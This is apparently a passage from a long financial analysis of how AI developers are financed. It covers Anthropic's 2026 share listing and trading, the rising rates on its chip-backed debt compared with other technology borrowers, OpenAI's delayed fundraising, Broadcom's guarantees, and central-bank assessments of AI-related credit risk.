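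The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares for the company, used their full option to buy 15% more shares. That raised the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. About $1.9 billion of this went to existing shareholders who sold shares. According to Anthropic (2026), the company received $91.6 billion before fees, plus $26 billion, also before fees, from the seven suppliers and partners that bought shares privately at the same price.

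Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in a few days, in a record share sale. If revenue stayed flat, the extra money would increase the amount left for non-computing costs through the end of 2030 from about $50 billion to about $85 billion. But $117.6 billion would cover almost exactly one year of computing commitments, at their average level between late 2027 and 2030.

Public buyers got very little control and none of the special rights that private investors often have. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a single share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the general vote. A separate trust can choose most of the board. Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against its public mission, and it asked buyers not to think of their purchase in "purely transactional terms".

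Founders who sell this much equity normally lose control of their company. Anthropic's founders have kept control, although buyers may have paid less for the shares as a result. Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 but thought the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, partly because nobody knew whether the founders would have control. Strong demand at $83 suggests that any discount was small.

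### How the shares have traded

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). They peaked at $115. By 24 November they had fallen as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

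Anthropic's shares fell 34% within four trading days, cutting the company's total value by about $700 billion. AI shares were falling generally, but Anthropic's had missed the sector's rally the day before, and the cause of the fall on 24 November wasn't immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

The share price has since recovered. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold shares at about $90 to $92 on 27 November, according to the official notice of the sale (Rao, *Form 4*, 2026). The shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, up 11% that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

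When a share price jumps on the first day, the company could perhaps have charged more, which is another possible cost of equity. Anthropic would have raised an extra $31 billion if it had sold its shares to the public at the opening price of $111.50. But it probably couldn't have sold all 1.1 billion shares at that price, and buyers who paid it would have lost about a quarter of their money within a week. The lower price on 4 December implies a cost of about $10 billion, though that estimate also depends on the day chosen.

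The market price is also an imperfect guide to what careful investors think Anthropic is worth. Funds that track a share index have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index, whatever their managers think of it. BNN Bloomberg reported an estimate from the analytics firm Intropic that such funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

### What public accounts change for lenders

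Listed American companies have to publish accounts every quarter, have an auditor check them every year, and promptly report major events such as a large new loan. Investors can sue if the figures are misleading. Once a company is listed, a lender no longer has to depend on whatever the company chooses to share, as KBRA did in June.

However, about 87% of the revenue Anthropic has reported since the start of 2023 came in the first nine months of 2026, which auditors have not yet checked.

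Anthropic's audited accounts for 2026 are due by the end of March 2027. They will probably be more useful to lenders than all the earlier ones, because they will cover a full year in which Anthropic was already very large. Newly listed companies can leave an assessment of their internal financial controls out of their first annual report, so lenders may have to wait until early 2028 for Anthropic's. Anthropic has also changed auditors, which is often routine, but a careful lender would want to know why.

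Lenders can also check a listed company's share price every day for signs of trouble. If the shares fall sharply, lenders can see that raising new equity has become harder, and they may ask for more collateral or refuse to renew a loan. Some of these alarms will probably be false, because the price can fall by a third in four trading days.

Anthropic's financial record is still short. The company has shown that it can raise an enormous amount of money from shareholders, which is useful to lenders, but it hasn't shown that it can repay a large debt from its own earnings.

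### OpenAI's unfinished round and delayed listing

OpenAI has had more trouble selling shares. In September 2026 it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that by late October the company had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. People familiar with the round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a public listing.

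A week later, OpenAI cut the amount to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares, as Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). By then it had secured about $11 billion and planned to approach wealthy individuals and families for more, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

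The HedgeCo article just cited says the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, while AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) says it doesn't. Either way, $20 billion would buy 1.6% of the company.

The lower valuation costs OpenAI little, too. At $1.4 trillion, the same $20 billion would have bought 1.4% of the company. The $10 billion shortfall is a bigger problem, because OpenAI expects to burn about that much cash every three months in 2027. The round was still incomplete on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

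OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing but that "it may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its expected date has moved several times since:

- In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).
- In September it ruled out 2026, with chief executive Sam Altman pointing to AI safety risks, as reported in The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).
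- In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.
- By 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported.

A listing in the spring would probably require audited accounts for 2026. In the first nine months of that year, OpenAI had an operating loss of roughly $30 billion on revenue of about $22 billion. Shareholders might accept those losses, since revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter alone and their shares would gain value if OpenAI succeeded. But a lender would see no operating profit to cover interest payments.

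## Is the short record really what makes AI developers pay more?

Lenders charge Anthropic far more than they charge Meta or Alphabet. The usual explanation is that Anthropic has only a few years of accounts, but its thinner profits, enormous commitments and few assets a lender could seize could also raise its rate. Comparing Anthropic with other technology companies that borrowed in 2025 and 2026, and checking whether its own interest rate fell as its record got longer, can help show how much the short record matters.

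### Eight technology loans

| Borrower and date | Founded | Rating | Profitability | Security | Yield | Approximate spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, November 2025 | 1998 | AA+ | Very profitable | None | about 4.7% | 0.6 points |
| Meta, October 2025 | 2004 | AA- | Very profitable | None | 4.875% | 0.8 points |
| SPV for Meta's Hyperion data centre, October 2025 | 2025 | A+ | Depends on Meta's rent | Data centre | 6.58% | 2.25 points |
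| SpaceX, June 2026 | 2002 | Investment grade | Losses overall, but a profitable satellite business | None | 5.875% | 1.4 points |
| Anthropic's junior chip debt, June 2026 | 2021 | BB+ (KBRA) | Small operating profit | Second claim on the chips | 8.5% | 4 points |
| CoreWeave, May 2025 | 2017 | BB- (Fitch) | Net loss | None | 9.25% | 5.1 points |
| Anthropic's junior chip debt, October 2026 | 2021 | BB+ (KBRA), BB (DBRS) | Small operating loss | Second claim on the chips | 10% plus fees | 5 points or more |
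| xAI, June 2025 | 2023 | None known | Heavy losses | First claim on assets | 12.5% | 8.7 points |

xAI is the AI developer that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Meta, Alphabet, CoreWeave and SpaceX (2026) announced their own rates, while those for xAI and Hyperion come from press reports at the time. Tunguz gives the ratings for Meta, Alphabet and the Hyperion SPV. The spreads for Anthropic's five-year debt use the yield on ten-year government bonds, so they are rougher than the others.

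Older borrowers generally paid less, but they also had higher profits and better ratings. By Tunguz's figures, Alphabet could repay all its debt with about two and a half months of operating profit, and Meta with five. Lenders would probably charge companies like these very little even if they were only five years old.

With eight loans and at least five differences between the borrowers, no statistical method could isolate the effect of age. Some pairs of loans are still useful to compare because they have something important in common.

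Lenders to Meta and to the Hyperion SPV both rely on Meta's record, because Meta's rent repays the SPV's $27 billion of debt. Meta set up the SPV with the investment firm Blue Owl and leases the data centre from it. The SPV still pays about 1.1 percentage points more than the 5.5% on the 20-year bonds Meta itself sold two weeks later. Part of the difference reflects real risk, because Meta can leave the lease early and has promised to cover only part of any loss that results. The rest is probably the price of a complicated new structure and of finding one investor, PIMCO, to take $18 billion of the debt. Anthropic's chip debt has similar features, so part of its high rate would probably remain if Anthropic were as old as Meta.

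xAI and Anthropic were both young when they borrowed, but xAI's spread was more than twice as large. xAI was two years old and Anthropic five. In the invented example earlier, which probably exaggerates the effect of age, a company's first five years lower its rate by only 2.3 points. The gap between xAI and Anthropic is 4.7 points, even though xAI's lenders had the first claim on its assets and Anthropic's had only the second claim on the chips. The obvious difference is that xAI was burning roughly $1 billion a month, while Anthropic was making an operating profit.

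CoreWeave is four years older than Anthropic, yet it paid a spread about a percentage point higher than Anthropic did in June 2026. CoreWeave had a lower rating, offered no collateral, and borrowed a year earlier, when conditions were different. Such factors can easily outweigh a company's age, though age may still matter.

Younger developers outside the United States provide little additional evidence. Mistral, a French developer, has borrowed from banks, which rarely publish the rates they charge. Chinese developers such as Z.AI can borrow in yuan, and Chinese government bonds yield far less than American ones, so even a published rate would be hard to compare with Anthropic's.

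### SpaceX, an old company with a new AI business

SpaceX is the most useful comparison because it combines an expensive AI business with a much longer history. It has been launching rockets for two decades, and its Starlink satellite internet service makes a profit. All three large credit rating agencies rate it investment grade, according to 华尔街见闻's *黑色星期五”的导火索* (2026).

SpaceX sold its first bonds on 23 June 2026, eleven days after listing its shares. Quartz (2026) reported that investors ordered nearly $90 billion of the bonds and that SpaceX increased the offering from $20 billion to $25 billion. SpaceX had $100.8 billion of cash.

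Despite all this, the ten-year bonds paid 1.4 percentage points more than government bonds and about half a point more than the bonds of Intel, a technology company with a similar rating. The banks had at first suggested a spread over government bonds about a quarter of a point higher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026).

Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds in the same month as SpaceX, so the two can be compared without adjusting for a change in government yields. SpaceX paid 6.6% on 20-year bonds and 6.65% on 30-year bonds, while Nvidia paid 5.55% and 5.625%. Both companies are more than 20 years old, so a short operating history can't explain the gap of about one percentage point.

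The gap has more to do with cash. SpaceX has lost a total of $41.3 billion since 2002, and S&P expects it to spend more than it brings in until at least 2030. The bond investor Grant Nachman, quoted in Quartz, explained the spread by saying, "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't." The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) cites an expert who called SpaceX's business both unusually strong and unusually hard to model. A long history doesn't make a company easier to model if it has just changed what it does.

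SpaceX's new bonds lost value within three days of their sale. By then, a large dealer was quoting the 30-year bonds at a spread up to 0.28 points wider than at the sale, according to Lane's *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). A widening of 0.28 points would cut their price by about 3.5%. Spreads on Nvidia's new long bonds had widened by about 0.08 points since their own sale.

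Tony Trzcinka, the Impax bond manager, told Bloomberg he had expected some weakness but not this much. He blamed the fall of more than $600 billion in SpaceX's market value, the extra bonds, and investors' difficulty in pricing an unusual company. In September the bonds still traded at wider spreads than their rating implied, according to 鲍. An investment-grade rating might therefore save Anthropic less than its bankers hope.

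SpaceX is an imperfect test because it is an old company but a new borrower. It had never sold a bond before June, and it had owned xAI for only about four months. In Diamond's model, lenders learn from a company's repayments, so two decades of rocket launches would do little to reassure them about lending to SpaceX. Some of the half-point SpaceX paid over Intel may have been because it was a new borrower.

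In mid-2025, before the merger, xAI borrowed for five years at 12.5% and had to pledge its assets. A year later SpaceX, which now owned xAI, borrowed for five years at 5.35% without pledging anything. SpaceX used the bonds to repay a $20 billion bridge loan that it had taken out in March to refinance existing debt, according to The DESK's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance*. That debt probably included xAI's.

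A drop of more than seven points is too large for one extra year of xAI's accounts to explain. xAI's business was still losing money, but its lenders could now rely on Starlink's profits and SpaceX's cash. SpaceX also had a longer financial history, and the effect of that history can't be separated from the effect of the profits and cash.

Comparing Anthropic with SpaceX helps put a rough upper limit on the effect of age. Anthropic's spread in June was about 2.6 points wider than SpaceX's. Besides being younger, Anthropic had a lower rating and no second business, and its lenders were in the junior layer, all of which would also widen the spread. The limit isn't strict, because Anthropic's lenders had chips as security and SpaceX's had none, which would have narrowed the gap. Still, it seems unlikely that age accounts for most of it.

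### Epoch AI's prediction of cheaper deals

If the short record is a large part of the problem, Anthropic's borrowing should get cheaper as it makes payments on time. Epoch AI predicted this in August 2026, arguing that the first deals would establish contracts, prices and a group of willing investors, and that rent payments would then build a record that made later deals easier to judge. If the early deals performed well, it said, later ones could be larger and cheaper.

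For its next chip deal, which was larger, Anthropic offered Blackstone a 10% coupon, or yearly interest rate, on $9 billion of junior debt, plus a discount and fees. The offer was made in October, according to 张's *AI融资成本攀升* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The junior debt in June had paid 8.5%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47% between the two deals.

Chang's *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (2026) also puts the total return above 10%, but the exact discount and fees aren't public. At a hypothetical price of $98 for every $100 of debt, Blackstone's yield would be about 10.5% if the whole sum came due after five years, or 10.8% if the SPV repaid the loan in equal yearly payments.

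Part of the increase had nothing to do with AI, because interest rates rose generally:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's junior chip debt, before fees | 8.5% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Ten-year US government bonds | about 4.5% | about 5% | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's spread | about 4 points | about 5 points | 1 point |
| SpaceX's most expensive debt | 6.65% | up to 8.75% | up to 2.1 points |

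Higher government yields therefore explain about a third of the rise in the coupon. A general rise in junk-bond spreads may explain a little more. An index of American BB-rated bonds yielded about 7% in October, roughly two points above government bonds. If that spread had been 1.7 points in June, its increase would explain another 0.3 points, leaving 0.7 points specific to AI debt or to Anthropic.

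SpaceX's borrowing helps show whether the higher cost applies to AI debt generally or only to Anthropic. In October SpaceX completed $40 billion of private credit borrowing, and the most expensive part cost up to 8.75%, according to Hoffman's *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (2026). That is 2.1 percentage points more than its most expensive bonds in June, a larger increase than Anthropic's before fees. SpaceX's record was no shorter in October than in June, so something else raised its borrowing costs, and having a longer history than Anthropic didn't prevent the increase.

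The two SpaceX figures are for different kinds of debt, though. The 6.65% was for 30-year bonds that investors could easily resell, while holders of private credit usually can't sell quickly. Lenders might have charged more for private credit even in June, so the 2.1-point difference probably overstates how much their view of SpaceX's credit had worsened.

Broadcom guarantees the senior loans in Anthropic's October deal and has a rating near the top of the A band, according to 华尔街见闻, so the lenders' risk hardly depends on Anthropic's record. 董 reported that the banks still insisted on a higher interest rate before signing. That increase must have come mainly from market conditions, but its size isn't public, so it can't be subtracted from the increase on the junior debt.

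A smaller, Anthropic-backed project in Norway had similar trouble. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that its debt carried high interest rates and a provision tied to a credit rating, and they took both as signs that lenders were nervous. The provision suggests that these lenders cared about credit quality as well as the amount of AI debt on sale.

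### Why the October debt cost more

Size is probably one reason. The October deal had at least $18 billion of junior debt, about four times as much as the June deal. The investors most willing to lend to Anthropic at 8.5% had already had a chance to do so, and each fund can hold only so much debt from one company. To sell four times as much, Anthropic had to attract investors who wanted a higher return.

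Unlike ordinary bond buyers, Blackstone also promised $9 billion before other investors had committed to the rest, which made the deal easier to complete. Large investors usually charge for such a promise. The other half of the junior debt may sell at a lower rate than Blackstone received, according to 张, so 10% may be higher than the market rate.

Blackstone told its partners that the deal was a rare chance to earn a high return on Anthropic-related debt before a listing and a better rating made the company's borrowing cheaper. Blackstone had a reason to praise its own deal, but if it believed this, it thought the interest more than covered the risk of default.

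Weaker protection for junior lenders doesn't seem to be the explanation, since they were slightly better protected in October. Suppose lenders in both deals thought that, after a default, the chips were equally likely to sell for any price between 40% and 100% of the total debt. The junior lenders would then expect to lose 89% of their money in the June deal and 74% in the October one.

With a safe rate of 4.5%, the break-even formula gives a yearly default chance of about 4.1% for the June rate of 8.5%. If that chance had stayed the same, the October debt should have cost only 8.3%, even after the rise in government yields. To break even at 10%, lenders would have to believe the chance of default had risen to 6.1%.

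The collateral might have been worse in October than in June. The October debt of $63 billion pays for about 1.5 gigawatts of chips, or $42 billion per gigawatt, compared with less than $35 billion in June. If buyers price used racks by their power capacity, the October lenders would recover a smaller share of the debt. But the newer racks may do more work with the same power, which would make them worth more.

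Most of the difference between 8.3% and 10% probably came from the size of the deal and the amount of AI debt on sale. Anthropic's chance of default is unlikely to have risen by half in four months. KBRA rated the new junior debt BB+ with a positive outlook, a slight improvement on the stable outlook in June, though another agency, Morningstar DBRS, rated it BB. Lenders did have some reason to worry, because Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter and kept signing contracts.

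Epoch AI could still be right, because four months is too short a record to test its claim. The first racks had only just begun to arrive by August, so Anthropic had made few rent payments by October. In the earlier invented example, four months without a default would lower a new borrower's rate from 10.6% to 10.4%. Nobody could detect a 0.2-point drop in a rate that rose 1.5 points for other reasons.

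Most outside investors also had no new accounts to study. The Financial Times reported the 10% offer on 17 October, nine days before Anthropic filed its accounts publicly.

The data-centre bonds from the previous winter fit Epoch AI's prediction better. Rates on bonds for Anthropic's sites fell from 7.75% at Lake Mariner in October 2025 to 6.25% at Meridian Arc six months later. But Google supported those bonds, and investors were keen to buy AI debt at the time. Rates fell when demand for AI debt was strong and rose when it was weak, and both changes were much larger than a few more months of payments could explain.

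### How much of the gap comes from the short record?

A company like Meta might have paid about 5.8% in October 2026, if its spread over government bonds was the same as a year earlier. Anthropic's junior debt cost 10% before fees, a gap of about 4.2 points. The 7% yield on BB-rated bonds divides this gap into two, and the June deal helps to divide it further:

| Part of the gap | Approximate size | Likely causes |
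| --- | --- | --- |
| Between Meta and a typical BB borrower | 1.2 points | Commitments, dependence on one kind of product, short record |
| Anthropic's premium over BB borrowers in June | 2 points | Unusual structure, junior claim on chips, uncertain technology, short record |
| Increase in that premium by October | 1 point | Too much AI debt on sale, larger deal, Blackstone's early promise |

The split between the last two rows assumes that yields on BB bonds rose by the same amount as government yields. If BB yields rose more, the June premium was larger and the increase since then was smaller.

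The short record can explain very little of the final percentage point, because the record got longer between the two deals. The Hyperion debt suggests that an unusual structure and a dominant investor can add about one point even when Meta pays the rent. The short record could therefore have contributed to the remaining point or so of the June premium and to the 1.2 points for the lower rating.

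The short record could therefore account for at most about 2.2 points, or half of the gap, and only if nothing else mattered in those two parts. Commitments and competition clearly matter, so about one point seems a more reasonable guess, though the true figure could be close to zero or close to two points. One point would be roughly a quarter of the gap, or $180 million a year on $18 billion of junior debt. It also falls between the smallest and largest effects that researchers found for ten more years of history in small firms, although that may be a coincidence.

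Losses explain little of Anthropic's rate, because its operating losses are small compared with its revenue. They would matter much more for OpenAI, which spends far more than it earns. If OpenAI borrowed without a guarantee, its rate might be closer to xAI's 12.5% than to Anthropic's 8.5% or 10%, though OpenAI has much more revenue than xAI had.

Anthropic's commitments probably explain more of its rate than its losses do, but they are easy to exaggerate. According to 华尔街见闻, YouTube financial commentator Kevin Paffrath subtracted about $231 billion of cash and expected share-sale proceeds from $800 billion of commitments, which left $569 billion. He assumed Anthropic would make a 40% profit on $80 billion of yearly revenue, or $32 billion, and concluded that it would need about 17 years of profit to cover the remainder.

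This calculation counts the same cost twice. A company's profit is what remains after it pays for computing, which makes up nearly all of the commitments. If Anthropic kept 40% of its revenue as profit, it would already be paying those bills. The danger is that its revenue will be too low to produce that profit.

The effects of a short record and of uncertain technology are the hardest to separate. A lender who worries that Anthropic could lose its customers to a better model might say that the company hasn't been through a bad year yet, which is a concern about both its short record and its technology.

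The sale of the remaining junior debt could provide better evidence than the October deal. If it takes place after Anthropic publishes its audited accounts in March 2027, and the rate falls while other AI borrowers pay about the same as before, a short record probably adds more than one percentage point to the rate. The banks' planned sale of $21 billion of senior bonds will be a much weaker test, because Broadcom's guarantee makes Anthropic's record almost irrelevant to the buyers.

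## Can this financing keep growing, and who loses if a developer stops paying?

AI developers may pay higher interest rates even when financing is still available. In August 2026, Epoch AI argued that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on how fast they add computing power, and Anthropic has raised far more since then. But most of Anthropic's chip debt relies on Broadcom's guarantees, so how much lenders will supply depends partly on who would bear the losses in a default.

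### Did lenders really back a $9 billion company?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its run-rate revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI later identified $49.7 billion of debt connected with the plan, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. If developers' revenue keeps growing, Epoch AI expects them to finance much larger projects with suppliers' support.

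This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because most of the debt came after Anthropic's revenue had grown. Lenders had provided only about $6 billion by the end of 2025. Another $9 billion came in April 2026, after Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $14 billion. The chip debt, about 70% of the total, came in June, when run-rate revenue was at least $47 billion. Epoch AI points out that investors arranged much of the financing before revenue jumped, but they could see the higher revenue by the time the chip deal was announced.

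Later events have mostly supported Epoch AI on how much money is available. October's chip deal was almost twice the size of June's, and it brought the total debt for Anthropic's chips and these five data centres to about $113 billion. That debt has also grown faster than Anthropic's revenue, rising from roughly one year of revenue in June to 1.7 years in October, based on third-quarter revenue times four.

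### More money at a higher price

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. A fund that bought these companies' new investment-grade bonds in proportion to the amounts issued would have put nearly a third of its money into computing, more than some managers will want.

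Other totals are lower because they cover less. In late October, 董 cited a Bloomberg count of more than $455 billion in AI financing. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more money in 2027.

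When both the amount of borrowing and its price rise, the likeliest explanation is that borrowers want more money and have to attract less willing lenders. If lenders had simply been withdrawing, the amount should have fallen. The evidence from the autumn fits the first explanation better, with some exceptions among weaker borrowers:

| Evidence | Amount available | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's October chip deal | Almost twice June's | Junior rate rose from 8.5% to 10% |
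| Bonds for a Kansas City data centre | Few buyers for about $300 million | Yield roughly doubled |
| Loans that banks couldn't resell | Less room for new loans | Some banks sold at a discount |
| Fall in AI shares | OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, while Anthropic's sale set a record | Companies must give up larger stakes to raise the same sum |

Of these, the unsold loans may have the most effect on how much financing is available. Slow sales can cut new lending sharply even if no borrower defaults. Suppose a bank is willing to hold $10 billion of AI loans at a time. If it sells each batch to other investors in three months, it can lend $40 billion a year. If each sale takes a year, it can lend only $10 billion.

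Some funds that buy such loans also have less money to spend. Business development companies are American funds that lend mostly to mid-sized businesses. Their investors have been withdrawing more than they put in, and the funds have limited withdrawals, according to 第一财经's summary of the Fed's report.

Borrowing costs have risen mainly for weaker borrowers. The same summary shows that investment-grade spreads have changed little since the spring and junk spreads have risen slightly, with both still below their long-term medians. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank found wider spreads among lower-rated borrowers linked to AI.

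The Bank of England also thinks AI investment may be raising interest rates for everyone by adding to the world's demand for capital. If so, that investment may have caused some of the half-point rise in American government yields between June and October, although the Bank puts more emphasis on energy prices and inflation.

AI shares fell sharply during the same period. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was about 12% below its October record on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of value in the week of 16 November, though Morningstar reports that prices then partly recovered. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 that week. Investors can evidently still provide a huge sum to a company they want to own when share prices are falling, but OpenAI's unfinished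 round suggests that they won't do so for every developer.

The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds in early 2027, which will test how much investors will lend and at what interest rate. Investors bought that much computing debt about every nine days in 2026, and they would probably buy these bonds at some price because Broadcom guarantees the loans behind them. The interest they demand above what Broadcom pays on its own bonds will therefore be more useful evidence than whether the bonds sell. A large difference would suggest that investors were tired of AI debt or disliked chips as security.

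### How many guarantees can Broadcom give?

According to KSL, Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it gave several such guarantees in a short time. Its two guarantees could already cost it up to $72.5 billion, about as much cash as its operations would generate in 21 months at the rate it reported in the spring.

Broadcom wants its lending platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for customers including OpenAI. The first two deals covered only about 2.5 gigawatts. At October's price per gigawatt, the other 17.5 would cost about $735 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed 69% of that, the same share as in October, it would take on about $507 billion of new guarantees, equal to 12 years of its cash flow.

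Broadcom would never owe that much at once, because each guarantee shrinks as the customer pays rent, and its cash flow should grow as it sells more chips. The customers may also order less than the platform allows. Still, neither Moody's nor Broadcom's own lenders seem likely to accept guarantees close to that size, and Nvidia reduced its planned guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site before signing. A shortage of companies able to give guarantees could therefore limit computing growth before lenders run out of money.

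Developers could avoid that limit if they earned enough to borrow on their own credit. But S&P's analysts warned in a September 2026 analysis of technology spending, which Semafor quotes, that "returns on investment will take years to realize". Anthropic's chip loans last only about five years. If the returns take longer than that, Anthropic will have to pay some of the rent with new loans or shareholders' money.

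### One default, step by step

Suppose Anthropic stops paying after it has borrowed all $97.5 billion of its two chip loans. It would owe slightly less than that, because it will have repaid some of the June loan before the last of the October chips arrive.

The SPVs that own the chips have no income except Anthropic's rent, so they default too. Their lenders can take the chips and have them sold. The table adds the two deals together and shows who loses at different sale prices:

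| Sale price as a share of the debt | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $17.1 billion | $2.4 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $24 billion | $24.8 billion | $0 |
| 20% | $24 billion | $54 billion | $0 |
| 0% | $24 billion | $72.5 billion | $1 billion |

At 80%, junior lenders bear almost the whole loss. At 50%, they lose everything and Broadcom loses slightly more. Broadcom could cover $24.8 billion with about seven months of cash flow, but it would also lose future orders and perhaps much of the $42 billion it has agreed to lend Anthropic through convertible notes.

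If Anthropic stopped paying, there would also be losses on the data centres. At the five sites Epoch AI counts, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays the companies that own the buildings, and those companies owe bondholders $15.2 billion. Without Anthropic's money, Fluidstack probably couldn't keep paying the owners, so Google would have to step in. That would cost Google up to $3.2 billion at Lake Mariner and about $7 billion at River Bend, minus whatever the buildings were worth to it.

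Anthropic also rents computing directly from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and has committed to pay them at least $279 billion. If it stopped paying, they could cancel construction they hadn't started, so they would lose less than the full amount. They would lose money on capacity they had already built if they had to rent it out for less. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose the most among the companies it rents from.

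The banks arranging October's senior debt would lose little unless Broadcom also failed to pay. After the planned bond sale, insurers, bond funds and other investors would hold about half of that debt.

Other investors generally hold the riskier debt from data-centre projects. According to the Fed, they include junk-bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders. The advocacy group AI Now Institute adds pension funds to the list in *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, and wants the US government to restrict their holdings of speculative data-centre debt.

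Life insurers may be holding too little capital against this debt if its ratings are too high. An insurer holding a bond rated BBB- that deserves BB would set aside less than half the capital it should. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reported in June that American insurance regulators were already examining whether the ratings of data-centre debt were reliable.

Some of the largest private lenders own life insurers. Apollo, for example, owns Athene. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, usually up to a cap, which is often $250,000 for an annuity. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) argues that this protection amounts to a hidden bailout for AI lenders. The funds collect the money from other insurers, which can deduct part of it from their taxes in many states. Taxpayers could therefore bear part of the loss,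 but only after an insurer had lost all its own capital.

### The largest known exposures

| Company | Exposure | Maximum amount | What sets the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | OpenAI's Ohio site | $105 billion | Cap on support for the first phase |
| Broadcom | Anthropic's chip loans | about $72.5 billion | $29 billion for June, 72.5% of unpaid rent for October |
| Broadcom | Notes from Anthropic | $42 billion, plus interest | Amount Anthropic may issue |
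| Blackstone | Junior debt in Anthropic's October deal | $9 billion | Amount it promised to lend |
| Google | Rent at Lake Mariner | $3.2 billion | Cap on its support |
| Oracle | Future sales to OpenAI | about $319 billion of revenue | Size of the contracts |

These amounts measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. Oracle's figure is revenue the company might not receive, and it would avoid large costs if it never built the data centres.

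The expected loss on a guarantee is far smaller than the maximum. Suppose Anthropic had a 4% chance of defaulting each year and its chips would then sell for half the debt. Broadcom's expected yearly loss on its guarantees would be 4% of $24.8 billion, or about $1 billion.

### What central banks and the IMF found

In November 2026, the Fed included a section on data-centre debt in its financial stability report for the first time. The section covered Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, which together had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees.

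The Fed doesn't discount future payments in these totals. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, although it is worth only about $9.7 billion today at 6% interest. The Fed therefore warns against comparing the totals directly with ordinary debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the seven companies also have more than $800 billion of ordinary debt, but Lichtenberg quotes Fed governor Michael Barr as expecting them to pass $800 billion only by the end of the year.

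The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector. Much of this is probably quite safe, because it includes lending to large technology companies and utilities as well as to data-centre developers and SPVs. A 1% loss would cost the banks about $10 billion in total. The Fed calls the banking system sound and includes these exposures in its annual stress test, which estimates how the banks would cope with a severe recession.

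Barr was more worried about not knowing who holds the debt. If investors can't tell which funds or banks would lose money, they may sell all of them at the first sign of trouble. In a survey of people working in financial markets between September and October, 87% of 23 respondents named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from half of 20 in the spring. Their worries included high share prices and AI-assisted cyberattacks as well as financing, so the survey is only a rough measure of concern about debt.

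The Bank of England added up the hyperscalers' debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees and got slightly more than $4 trillion. The Fed's totals come to at least $3.8 trillion and probably include many of the same obligations. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and finds that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to another. So far, the Bank has seen little such spread, and the British financial system has held up well.

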